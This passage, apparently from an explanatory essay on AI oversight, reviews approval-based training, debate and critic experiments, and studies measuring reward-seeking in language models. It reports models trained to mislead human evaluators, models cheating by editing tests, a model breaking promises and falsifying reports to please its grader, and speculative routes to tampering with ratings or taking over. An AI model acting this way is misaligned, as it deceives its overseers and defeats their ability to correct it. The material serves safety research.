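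These payoffs weaken the guarantee that came from random review. B sees a random sample of proposals but chooses which of them the operator scores. It mostly chooses cases where it expects to win the argument, so A gets little direct feedback on errors that B doesn't expect to be able to demonstrate.

### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano rests the proposal on three hopes. One is *explicability*, which means that AI systems can explain their proposed actions nearly as well as they can choose them, and that the explanations are rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. This is demanding, because it is much easier to train a system to fly a drone by its results than to train one that can explain to a person why a particular motor command was right.

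*Efficacy* means that an operator with AI assistants can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. *Soundness* means that A cannot learn to find proposals that are useless but immune to criticism, such as one that damages the operator's judgement or her software when she looks at it.

The hopes are hard to satisfy because the feedback is limited. A has to learn good behaviour from ratings of its explanations alone. The operator can train her assistants however she likes, but she has no outside source to check whether their joint verdicts are right. Running the procedure reveals some attacks on its soundness, but too late if they are catastrophic. Explicability and efficacy are trivial when a demonstration would settle the matter, because the operator can let the system do the task and score the result. They matter when a person can't tell whether the task has succeeded, when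 the task takes a very long time, or when a demonstration would let the system interfere with its rating.

Christiano divides attacks on the operator into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. If A deceives her, B or another assistant may be able to correct her. If A threatens her, or compromises her computer so that it registers approval before she has consulted B, a rebuttal would not help. His main defence is a community of AI systems. The operator works with many slightly weaker systems before she deals with A, and she can consult other systems as capable as A during the evaluation. He thinks it is unclear how well this would work once the systems are much more intelligent than their users.

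An earlier version of the proposal added a slightly less intelligent filter, C, to check everything from A or B before the operator saw it. Christiano withdrew this defence because A and B might implicitly communicate with C through the material it was filtering. C's limitations would then no longer show what it would let through, and B or a new assistant could do the same job. He wrote that the mistake might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

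### Amplification by approval

The operator's assistants can improve along with the system they help to judge. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers a question with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, developers repeatedly train M to copy the answers of Amp(M). Repeating this without limit leads to a vast tree of people consulting one another. In approval-based amplification, developers instead train M to earn the highest approval from Amp(M), and the improved model then helps the person give the next round of approval.

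The limit of that second process is a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of the part of the tree below it. A safety guarantee would have to cover every model in the tree, since any of them might be gaming its approval. Hubinger thinks such a guarantee would be quite difficult to get, because the method directly rewards M for fooling the person. Developers could recover the tree of people by scoring each answer on how close it is to what the person would have done before seeing it. But as with the imitation version of counterfactual oversight, M would then not be rewarded for an idea the person would not have had.

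People may recognize good ideas they could never have produced, but they also approve of ideas that merely sound good. Developers will soon notice a bad idea that fails the first time someone tries it. But Hubinger points out that if a bad idea takes years to fail, approval-based training will at first look more successful than it is.

### Why the description still counts

Even with sampling, withholding and decoupling, the overseer still has to read or hear some description of the proposal, and training favours whatever earns approval when the overseer sees it. Unlike these measures, AI assistance can change how the overseer reads the description.

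Suppose an overseer approves a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability e. A system that knows the right answer then raises its chance of approval by t − e if it gives that answer instead of a wrong one. AI help is useful to the extent that it widens this gap, either by exposing wrong answers or by giving the overseer better reasons to accept right ones.

However, an average value of e can be misleading. Suppose the overseer approves 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of wrong answers that cite invented statistics. Compared with a right answer, an ordinary error lowers the system's expected approval by 0.6, while a wrong answer with invented statistics raises it by 0.05. If the system tries inventing statistics during training, training will reinforce it. Testing an overseer on ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor way to predict how they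 will fare against a system trained on their approval.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how people judged a model's answers before and after feedback training. In the reading task, a small Llama model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

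The researchers tried two reward models for reading, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on people's judgements of answers with arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
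|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed all of them. In one example, a program that passed every test the evaluator wrote passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full tests.

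Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the reading experiment's code. The training run had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, according to a check using GPT-4o. The reward models were never given the passage. So the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score only how the argument sounded. When the critics repeated the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

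The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They reran only the general-preferences setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had milder flaws, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

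Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly standard training produces the effect. Their criticism is convincing on that point, but the human judgements in the original study still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Those judgements are most informative about training in which whatever gives the reward cannot check the answer, and an overseer of a system more capable than themselves could easily be in that position.

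### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

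Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to about 55 words a message, instead of its usual 294.

The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

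In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new gift. The AI's effect in the policy conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

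Unlike these participants, who gave opinions on policy after hearing one side, overseers usually judge whether something is right, can take time to check, and may have an assistant arguing the other side. But the fading of persuasion does little to protect an overseer's rating, because training uses the rating given at the time. The slower, shorter messages suggest limiting how much a system may write in support of its own proposal as an easy precaution, though some good proposals need long explanations.

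### Help from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested an arrangement close to Christiano's. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, rather than a human, then judged whether the solution was correct. In a comparison format called consultancy, the same judge heard only the proposer defend its solution.

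The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, rose by 14.0 to 15.7 points. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good. The judges in those pairings also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so with only five pairings it is hard to separate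 the effect of these conditions from that of general ability. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The largest recent experiment with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants chose which statement they believed, once before the exchange and once after. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table compares debate with a single adviser told to argue for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

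| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

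Debate significantly improved people's judgements, while the single adviser did not. But after a debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's gain and the large drop for Gemma, a small open model, were both significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's drop under debate could have been chance.

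*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with COVID-19 claims, found a similar contrast among people with mainstream and sceptical views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people, so the doubts about AI judges may apply only to some models and subjects.

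Debate did not help in every study with people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) asked human raters whether sentences were factually correct and focused on cases where the AI model was unsure. Unaided raters were right in 69.3% of these cases and the model in 60%. Most kinds of assistance improved the ratings when the AI assistant had reached the right verdict, but a debate or a bare list of search results gave no significant improvement even then. More directive help, such as a firm verdict from the assistant, could add to raters' errors because they tended to follow the assistant when it was wrong.

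### Training against a judge with help

A critic that helps an overseer judge a fixed set of answers might fail once the system has trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on hard mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model to win approval from a weaker Gemini judge that did not change during training. The judge never saw the reference answers, which the researchers used only to measure results.

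Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less often. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy over many more training steps.

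Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the reference answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Maintaining peak accuracy matters more in practice than the critic's small improvement to it, because developers without reference answers would not know when to stop training. The solver learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but Kenton and colleagues could compensate by letting the solver reply to the critic.

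These results depended on restraining the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words. They think that without some restraint like this, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default. They also concede that short critiques can leave out details the judge needs. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

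The payoffs help explain this. A critic that earns 1 − r gains nothing by admitting that a solution is correct, since doing so raises r. In Christiano's procedure, B can earn 0 by staying silent and loses 1 if the operator rejects its challenge. This penalty discourages challenges that B expects the operator to reject, but it would not have stopped the long critiques, because the judge nearly always accepted them.

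### When refuting is easier than persuading

The case for debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, because a critic needs to find only one fault in a story that the liar has to keep consistent throughout. For example, a system might support a proposal with 37 claims, one of which is false. If each claim takes two minutes to check, an overseer needs 74 minutes to check them all, but only two minutes to check the false one once a critic has pointed it out.

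That advantage depends on the fault being easy for the overseer to check. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could offer an input on which a program failed, or an example that a proposed rule did not fit. For the tax return, a critic could point to a dividend on the owner's bank statement that is missing from the form. If the return relies on a doubtful reading of the law, the owner may hear two confident arguments and have no way to choose between them. Researchers working on the theory of debate regard persuasive arguments that a judge can't easily evaluate as a central problem, and are still designing protocols to deal with it.

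The critic can also lie. An honest solver then has to refute each false accusation, and if checking one takes two minutes, a critic who makes thirty can use up an hour. The runaway critiques in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments were of this general kind, persuasive because of their length.

Carro and colleagues found a further reason for doubt when groups of AI judges discussed a debate they had just read. The researchers had given some judges correct background beliefs and others false ones. In groups of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with correct beliefs gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with false beliefs adopted it in 17.7%. Groups of seven copies showed the same pattern. When the judges were different models, the pattern reversed, clearly in groups of seven and less certainly in groups of three. The researchers say the judges with false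 beliefs may have held to their instructions more firmly, so the results are weak evidence that falsehood is more persuasive in general. They are better evidence that copies of one model follow the majority, which makes a panel of identical assistants a poor safeguard.

AI debaters may be more persuasive when they believe what they say. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this for subjective questions, which have no answer key. The effect would favour the truth only as far as the models' beliefs are accurate. Two debaters built from the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and on those questions the debater arguing for the wrong answer would be more persuasive.

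All of these experiments concern deception that a rebuttal could in principle correct. None let the proposer threaten the judge or alter the record of the verdict. If an assistant hides the critic's reply, or frightens its owner into approving the return, the quality of the rebuttal doesn't affect the score.

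## What a system trained on approval comes to pursue

Whether an assistant would hide a critic's reply, given the chance, depends on its goals, and the remedies so far change only what training rewards. Even if one of them worked perfectly, several different goals could still lead to the same well-rated behaviour in training.

Simpler systems have already shown the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays learned to recognize which hospital had taken them.

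### One training record, four goals

Suppose the personal assistant learned from withheld proposals. Its owner rated each one after careful thought, the assistant could not reach the rating software, and it now prepares accurate tax returns. It might have learned to do good work, to please its owner, or to score well with whoever does the grading. It might also have learned to pursue reinforcement, meaning a training update that makes its behaviour more common.

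The ratings can't distinguish these goals. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same ratings, because δ(s, a) depends on the situation and the action, not the motive. Low ratings for tampering don't separate them either, because an assistant that cared only about its score would also have stopped proposing to edit the survey form when that proposal earned 0.1.

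Now the owner goes on holiday and asks a nephew, who is easily impressed by large refunds, to grade the next return. The owner wrongly believes that the cost of keeping a dog is deductible, but this deduction never came up in training. A maintenance job has given the assistant access to the rating software. For each task, the software stores the mark shown on the screen and a separate copy used for training.

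| What the assistant wants | What it does |
|---|---|
| To do good work | Reports all the income and leaves out the dog |
| To please its owner | Deducts the dog |
| To score well with whoever grades | Omits income so that the nephew sees a large refund |
| To be reinforced | Hands in anything and overwrites the copy that training reads |

The AI safety organization Redwood Research gives a similar programming example in *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay about goals that training might favour. A system that wanted the reward used in training would exploit a bug to overwrite that reward, even if its code failed the tests and the logged reward stayed low. Withholding gave the assistant no practice at any of this, but also no reason to prefer the first goal in the table to the other three.

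### Habits without a wish for reward

All four descriptions assume that the assistant has a goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner challenged one version of that assumption in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Højmark and colleagues cite the essay for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or representing it internally.

The assistant is rated after it acts, and a high rating strengthens whatever produced the action. If it earned 0.8 after comparing a tax return with bank statements line by line, it becomes more inclined to compare documents line by line. This can happen even if the network has no concept of a rating. An assistant that learned only such habits might ignore the rating software even with full access to it, because its training never connected the software with its actions.

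Some reward hacking also works this way. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, with no understanding that anyone was scoring it. A coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about the grader. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano notes that agents selected for maximizing reported approval in test cases need not maximize it elsewhere, just as people don't reliably maximize their number of descendants.

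The argument for expecting a goal is that one goal can replace many habits. Redwood Research suggests that a pattern of thought that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than one that applies only to tax returns. "Find out what the grader wants and do it" would be useful in almost any training task, if the model has enough information about its situation to form that thought. But Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such goals will arise, and says training may instead produce a mix of drives that happens to score well.

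Turner argues that a system can get high reward without learning to want reward, but this doesn't rule out that some systems do learn to want it. A system that acts only from habit can also do harm, for example by flattering people without wanting their approval. But it is much less likely to seek the grader's approval in ways it has never tried, so it matters which kind of system training produces.

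### Implanting opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tried to measure this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scorer in a test or a monitor during deployment. A model might be reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in conversation, so the measurement applies only to the kind of task tested.

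Some models reveal the tendency in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. It may also disbelieve a claim about the grader in its prompt, or recognize the claim as a test.

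The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further with a technique called synthetic document finetuning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, their full paper from July 2026, gives the details.

1. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turns each authority's side of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
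3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without restating the preferences, and count how often each copy uses the style.

The documents describe what the authorities reward but never show an AI system acting on that information, because the model might simply imitate the example.

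The second authority is there because a model may infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials with one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that learned only what the grader wanted might similarly assume that users wanted it too. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences rules out that assumption.

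If R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) is the rate at which the model uses style f when the documents give those preferences to the grader G and the other authority D, the grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. A rate R already near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), when they average across tasks.

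They used three style choices with no right answer: compact list expressions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which served as a control because there is little reason for it to affect how a model writes code.

### What the measurements found

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. When the choice was between list comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over the user by 81 points. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained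 to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader when the two conflicted.

The researchers blame that model, not the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the extra training moved it toward users, but not far enough. The explanation is plausible but comes from the people who built both the test and the model, which is a reason to trust changes between versions of a model more than the size of any single gap.

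For a more independent check, a separate team at Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on the choice between list expressions and loops, averaging over the three opposing authorities. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests. Redwood's team had also formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up cheating more readily.

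The main experiment used four snapshots of a model from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 separate models from each snapshot, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest snapshot and the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was weaker on some tasks. On coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma, for example, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and user had grown.

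They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a supervisor's permission to finish a programming task, and it could get that permission only by promising never to use a certain file-editing tool. It then needed the tool, and the table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
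|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed greatly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then nearly always kept its word, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its good behaviour therefore depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and might disappear if that belief changed. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

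### How far to trust the measurements

Later snapshots may remember the documents better. They mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, and the researchers found that this explained part of the rise. The gap still appeared to grow when they kept only cases in which the model recalled a preference correctly. But this comparison rests on little data, because the filter left at most 1.1% of the early snapshot's answers on each of the ten task sets added for this experiment. Longer reasoning did not explain the trend, which also appeared among answers of similar length.

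Højmark and colleagues list other limits. The trend comes from one training run of one model family, on mostly short and simple tasks. They had to adjust the documents and the training a lot before the method worked, so a gap of zero on a new model might mean only that the method failed. They did not check broadly whether the finetuning changed the models in unrelated ways. A more capable model might also recognize the implanted beliefs as false and hide its real preferences.

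The choice of authorities may also have affected the results, because an automatic grader that checks quotation marks is more believable than company leaders who care about them. The researchers asked the early and late snapshots how realistic the documents seemed. The later one was slightly more sceptical, but about equally so for every authority, which is some evidence against this explanation. A model might also follow a grader's style innocently, because it takes the grader's criteria to define the task, as a student does with an exam's marking scheme. This innocent explanation is less plausible for the broken promises.

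Finally, the snapshots had received no safety training, so their gaps are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. They are useful as evidence of what reinforcement learning does when no safety training counteracts it. They show that a model can come to follow its grader against its developers' wishes, and Turner's argument is compatible with that possibility.

The experiments also did not include models trained with withheld or decoupled ratings, but the results from the cheating models suggest that such ratings could help indirectly. Rewarding models for cheating made them more attentive to the grader, so a scheme that never rewards tampering would remove one source of this tendency. It would not remove every source, because a model that accurately predicts what the grader rewards earns a high score even when the grader rewards the right thing.

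### Three kinds of reward-seeker

The measured gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified so that it can pursue something else later. Redwood Research distinguishes three simple goals that training might favour, but expects real systems to have blurred mixtures of them.

One system might pursue *reward on the current episode*, where an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. Another might pursue the highest *return on a single action*, the total of immediate and later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning credits to that action. If the only reward comes at the end of a task and later rewards count in full, every action has the same return, so these two systems behave alike. A third might pursue *continued deployment*, which means being the system that does the work after training, and it will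 give up reward if a high score would get it withdrawn.

Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to detect a system that wants reward within the current episode. Developers truthfully offer the system full control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it, while a system that wants to be deployed should decline and continue to appear well-behaved.

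The test works only if the system believes the offer, and it has good reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt and retrain it. If the developers train against bad results, they may teach the system to disbelieve the next offer, or they may favour a system that wants deployment and is better at hiding that. Redwood Research fears that repeatedly removing visible problems could leave developers with the problems that are hardest to see.

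The remedies from earlier sections would restrain these systems to different degrees. The table covers systems that have already acquired their goals, perhaps in earlier training, and believe that the remedy is in force. Its entries are inferences from how the remedies work, not experimental results.

| Scheme | Wants reward on the whole task | Wants return on one action | Wants continued deployment |
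|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding scored actions | May tamper now to raise scores for later proposals | Gains nothing by tampering | May use unscored actions to secure its position |
| Decoupled approval | May tamper to raise the ratings on record | Gains nothing on average from tampering that lifts all ratings equally | May tamper with whatever decides its future |
| Approval by foresight (MONA) | May set up an easy later score | Has no reason to set up a later score, but may tamper within one step | May set up whatever keeps it in use |
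| Scoring only unread forecasts | Gains nothing by influencing readers | Gains nothing by influencing readers | May shade published forecasts to please readers |

Decoupled approval is the least obvious case. Suppose the assistant tampers while asking for a rating of honest work, and this raises the recorded rating from 0.7 to 5.7. Such bonuses cancel out in training, so tampering would not help an assistant that wanted its own action reinforced. But an assistant that wanted high recorded ratings would gain 5 points each time, even though training had never rewarded it for tampering.

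Redwood Research suggests using MONA deliberately to favour systems that care about the return on one action, because seizing control of anything important in a single action would be nearly impossible. Developers could later drop the approval term for real work, so that every action had the same return and the system coordinated its actions on the task. But MONA might produce a patchwork of other drives instead. The system might also coordinate its actions to take over the reward system, since whichever action gained control could reward the rest while giving up almost nothing. Redwood Research therefore takes little comfort from the difficulty of such coordination.

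More reflection or better advice for the overseer would not restrain any of the three once they could alter the record. But the goal affects how useful an AI critic would be. When one copy of a model checks another, a critic that pursues reward on its own episode has no reason to protect the other copy and will probably report it. Redwood Research expects this to last only until the misbehaviour becomes too subtle for people to confirm, or the other copy learns to persuade or trick the critic. A critic that pursues continued deployment might stop reporting sooner, because exposing the other copy could get them both withdrawn.

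### Raters who might come later

A system that pursues a high rating also has to judge whose rating will count. Christiano's 2014 proposal warned of fraudulent ratings, simulators and programs that imitate the overseer. In *Approval directed agents* he adds why a wrong overseer could be hard to notice. Suppose the developers accidentally specify some other intelligent being as the overseer. That being would want to keep its influence, so it would approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the developers. An agent that followed its approval would deceive them, even if the agent had no hidden aim of its own.

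Redwood Research extends this worry to the future. A system might expect later AI systems to take power and reward whatever had helped them. If it cared about rewards that far away, it would have a reason to help now, and would behave much like a system that had wanted a takeover all along. Redwood Research also mentions a related possibility described by Carlsmith. A system that cares only about the near future might believe that it lives in a simulation run by an AI that has already taken over, and that this AI rewards work toward a takeover, in which case the reward could arrive immediately.

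A calculation with invented figures shows what the argument needs. Suppose the assistant gives a 0.1% chance to a later authority replacing its owner's ratings. The owner would give 0.8 for honest work and 0.1 for helping that authority, while the authority would give V for help and nothing for honest work. Helping has the higher expected rating when

0.001V + 0.999 × 0.1 > 0.999 × 0.8,

which requires V to be about 700 or more. If the assistant cared about ratings only up to 1, it would have to think the authority at least 41% likely. A remote possibility can therefore outweigh the owner only if the assistant cares about enormous rewards.

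Redwood Research suggests it might not, because many training methods limit how much a single update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return brings no extra reinforcement. Training might then favour a system that cares less and less about further reward. The assistant would also need some reason to expect one particular authority rather than another. A future human government could promise to reward honesty, and a different simulator could reward the opposite of what the first one wanted.

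Withholding and decoupling offer little protection here, because they control how today's ratings are collected but cannot prevent someone from rating the same action years later. A system that cares only about the return on one action isn't necessarily safe either, since the later rating would still be of that action. Redwood Research suggests that developers might delete a monitor's transcripts so that nobody could later train on those decisions. Deleting them would not rule out other forms of reward or protect against a simulator.

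This is all highly speculative. Christiano called most of his cases obscure, and Redwood Research puts its main statement of the idea in a table note marked as speculation. Neither offers an experiment. The argument holds only if a system wants reward, thinks about distant or hidden raters, and believes they would keep their promises. Højmark and colleagues showed something much narrower, that a model's belief about an ordinary grader can change what it does. Their method could perhaps test the larger claim by implanting opposite beliefs about what a future authority would reward.

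### Approving the reasoning as well as the act

Christiano saw that an agent that chooses its actions by predicted approval might still have internal goals. To predict its overseer well, it might search for calculations that improved its predictions, and in doing so it would be pursuing an outcome. He thought the most important question for further work was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without such goals.

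His proposed answer is to apply approval to internal decisions too. The agent would perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it, not because it served some further goal. Suppose the assistant, looking for a tax return that will get a high rating, could search for omissions that take a week to discover. The resulting return might earn 0.9, but the owner would object to the search. An assistant that needed approval for each step would never begin that search, so it would not deliberately exploit the owner's honest errors. It could still produce a faulty return by accident, through steps that all looked sensible.

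This approach can't require approval for every operation, because working out whether the overseer would approve itself takes many small operations, and the process would never end. Christiano notes that systems built to pursue goals have the same limit, since at the lowest level a program just carries out its next instruction. He would let simple rules handle the small steps, and have the developers choose and improve those rules so that the whole system did what the overseer wanted.

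He thought this was practical for at least some parts of a system. He had recently written a program that used a crude rule to choose between two methods at each step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with his preferred method, and trained a model to predict his choice and to ask him when unsure. A system built from many such parts could make decisions too subtle for him to follow, even though he would have approved of each part.

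The obstacle is that developers need access to those internal decisions. Christiano contrasts his proposal with a black-box search, which tries many possible agents and keeps those that behave well in tests. Such a search uses little data about approval and doesn't control what happens inside the agents. The resulting agent may pursue the measure used in the search, or something else that matched that measure in the tests. Christiano thought people were unlikely to build a whole intelligent system this way, and expected the method to be more common for components such as a network that recognizes objects.

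Large language models have cast doubt on that expectation. Training adjusts a model's internal workings directly, so it is more than a blind search, but the ratings are still based on the model's output. Developers don't choose the internal steps and mostly can't read them.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer could rate that text. But the text is also an output, so training on its ratings would favour reasoning that looks acceptable, and the model would again be influencing the overseer through its description. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. To approve of the reasoning itself,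 an overseer would need to read such activity and understand what the model was doing with it.
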